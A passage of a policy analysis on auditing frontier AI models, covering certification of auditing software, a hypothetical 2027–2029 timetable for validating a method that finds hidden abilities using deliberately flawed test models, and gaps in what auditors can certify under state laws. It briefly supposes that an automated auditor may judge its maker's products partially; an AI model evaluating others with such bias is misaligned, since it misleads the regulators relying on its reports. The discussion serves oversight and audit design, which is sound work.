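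It might be better to approve auditing tools separately from the people who use them, as the United States does with police breath tests. The federal government lists the instruments that meet its specifications, and states certify the officers who use them. An AI regulator could likewise test auditing software on models with planted flaws and on clean models, and treat each update as a change of method.

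If most firms bought the same approved software, they would all miss the same flaws, and a second opinion would add little. The automated auditors that researchers tested in 2026 ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so an audit firm's software may well run on a model made by the company under audit. A model may not evaluate its maker's other products impartially, so an audit report should name the model used, and a second audit should use a model from another company.

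With automation, there is thus less reason to examine people on how to run tests and more reason to approve whoever signs the report, because someone still has to choose the scope, check that the transcripts support the conclusion and answer for mistakes. The final text of SB 813, reproduced by GovBuddy, defines an AI auditor as a person or organisation, so a firm that uses software remains responsible for what it reports.

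### A timetable from 2027 to 2029

Suppose that on 1 January 2027, the day SB 813 takes effect, a public body starts to validate a single method of finding hidden abilities and to train a group of auditors. Nobody has done either for frontier models, so the durations here are rough guesses.

Validation might take 15 months. The researchers spend three months writing a plan and setting the pass mark, then four months building 100 flawed models and 59 clean ones. Testing takes about five months if five human teams share the 159 audits and spend three days on each. Outside review takes another three months.

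Training the first group might take 18 months: three to write the course and recruit candidates, 12 for supervised work and three for an examination. Forensic pathologists also do a supervised year. If candidates needed three years of experience, as senior toxicologists do, the first group would not qualify until mid-2030.

| Date | What happens under the laws and the accord | Progress on the method | Progress of the trainees |
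|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for companies in the accord to hire an auditor | Not started | Not started |
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect | Planning starts | Recruitment starts |
| 1 January 2028 | Illinois audits begin; California's criteria are due | Tests finished; outside review starts | Nine months into supervised work |
| 1 January 2029 | California requires registration for covered audits | Available for nine months | Qualified for six months |

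If these guesses are right, the method would be ready three months after the Illinois audits begin, and the trainees six months after. Anthropic has proposed a faster schedule. According to the Assembly committee, its proposed law would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The researchers in this example would still be building their test models then.

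The method would also be going out of date before it was ready. At one release every two months, a leading developer would release about seven models during the 15 months of validation. The researchers would have to repeat some of the work on newer models, though automated auditors would speed this up. Even then, they would have validated only one method, and only for the kinds of flaws they had planted.

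Auditors can perform many of the legal duties on time without any such method. By 2028 they could compare a developer's records with its published policies, check who approved each release, and test the company's security with established techniques. They could disclose conflicts of interest and preserve their evidence. These tasks would cover much of the report that Illinois requires and most of the work in a covered audit in California. Auditors could also report any dangerous behaviour they managed to demonstrate.

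Auditors would be relying on unproven methods if they drew reassuring conclusions about the models themselves. An auditor in 2028 will probably be unable to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards would stop attackers who use techniques the auditor did not try. The Illinois ban on misleading safety statements could raise the question of whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, and California's IVOs must be able to assess risks in general. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it, would require a judgement every six months on whether a developer's plans adequately reduce catastrophic risk.

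An honest auditor would describe what it tried and say that the evidence was insufficient. But the Illinois law requires an overall statement on whether the developer has substantially complied, so a less careful auditor could give that statement without mentioning the gaps in the evidence. Illinois could fix this by requiring every report to list the safety claims for which the auditor had no validated method. California's agency has a year left to write its criteria, and it could require the same list from auditors as a condition of designating them.
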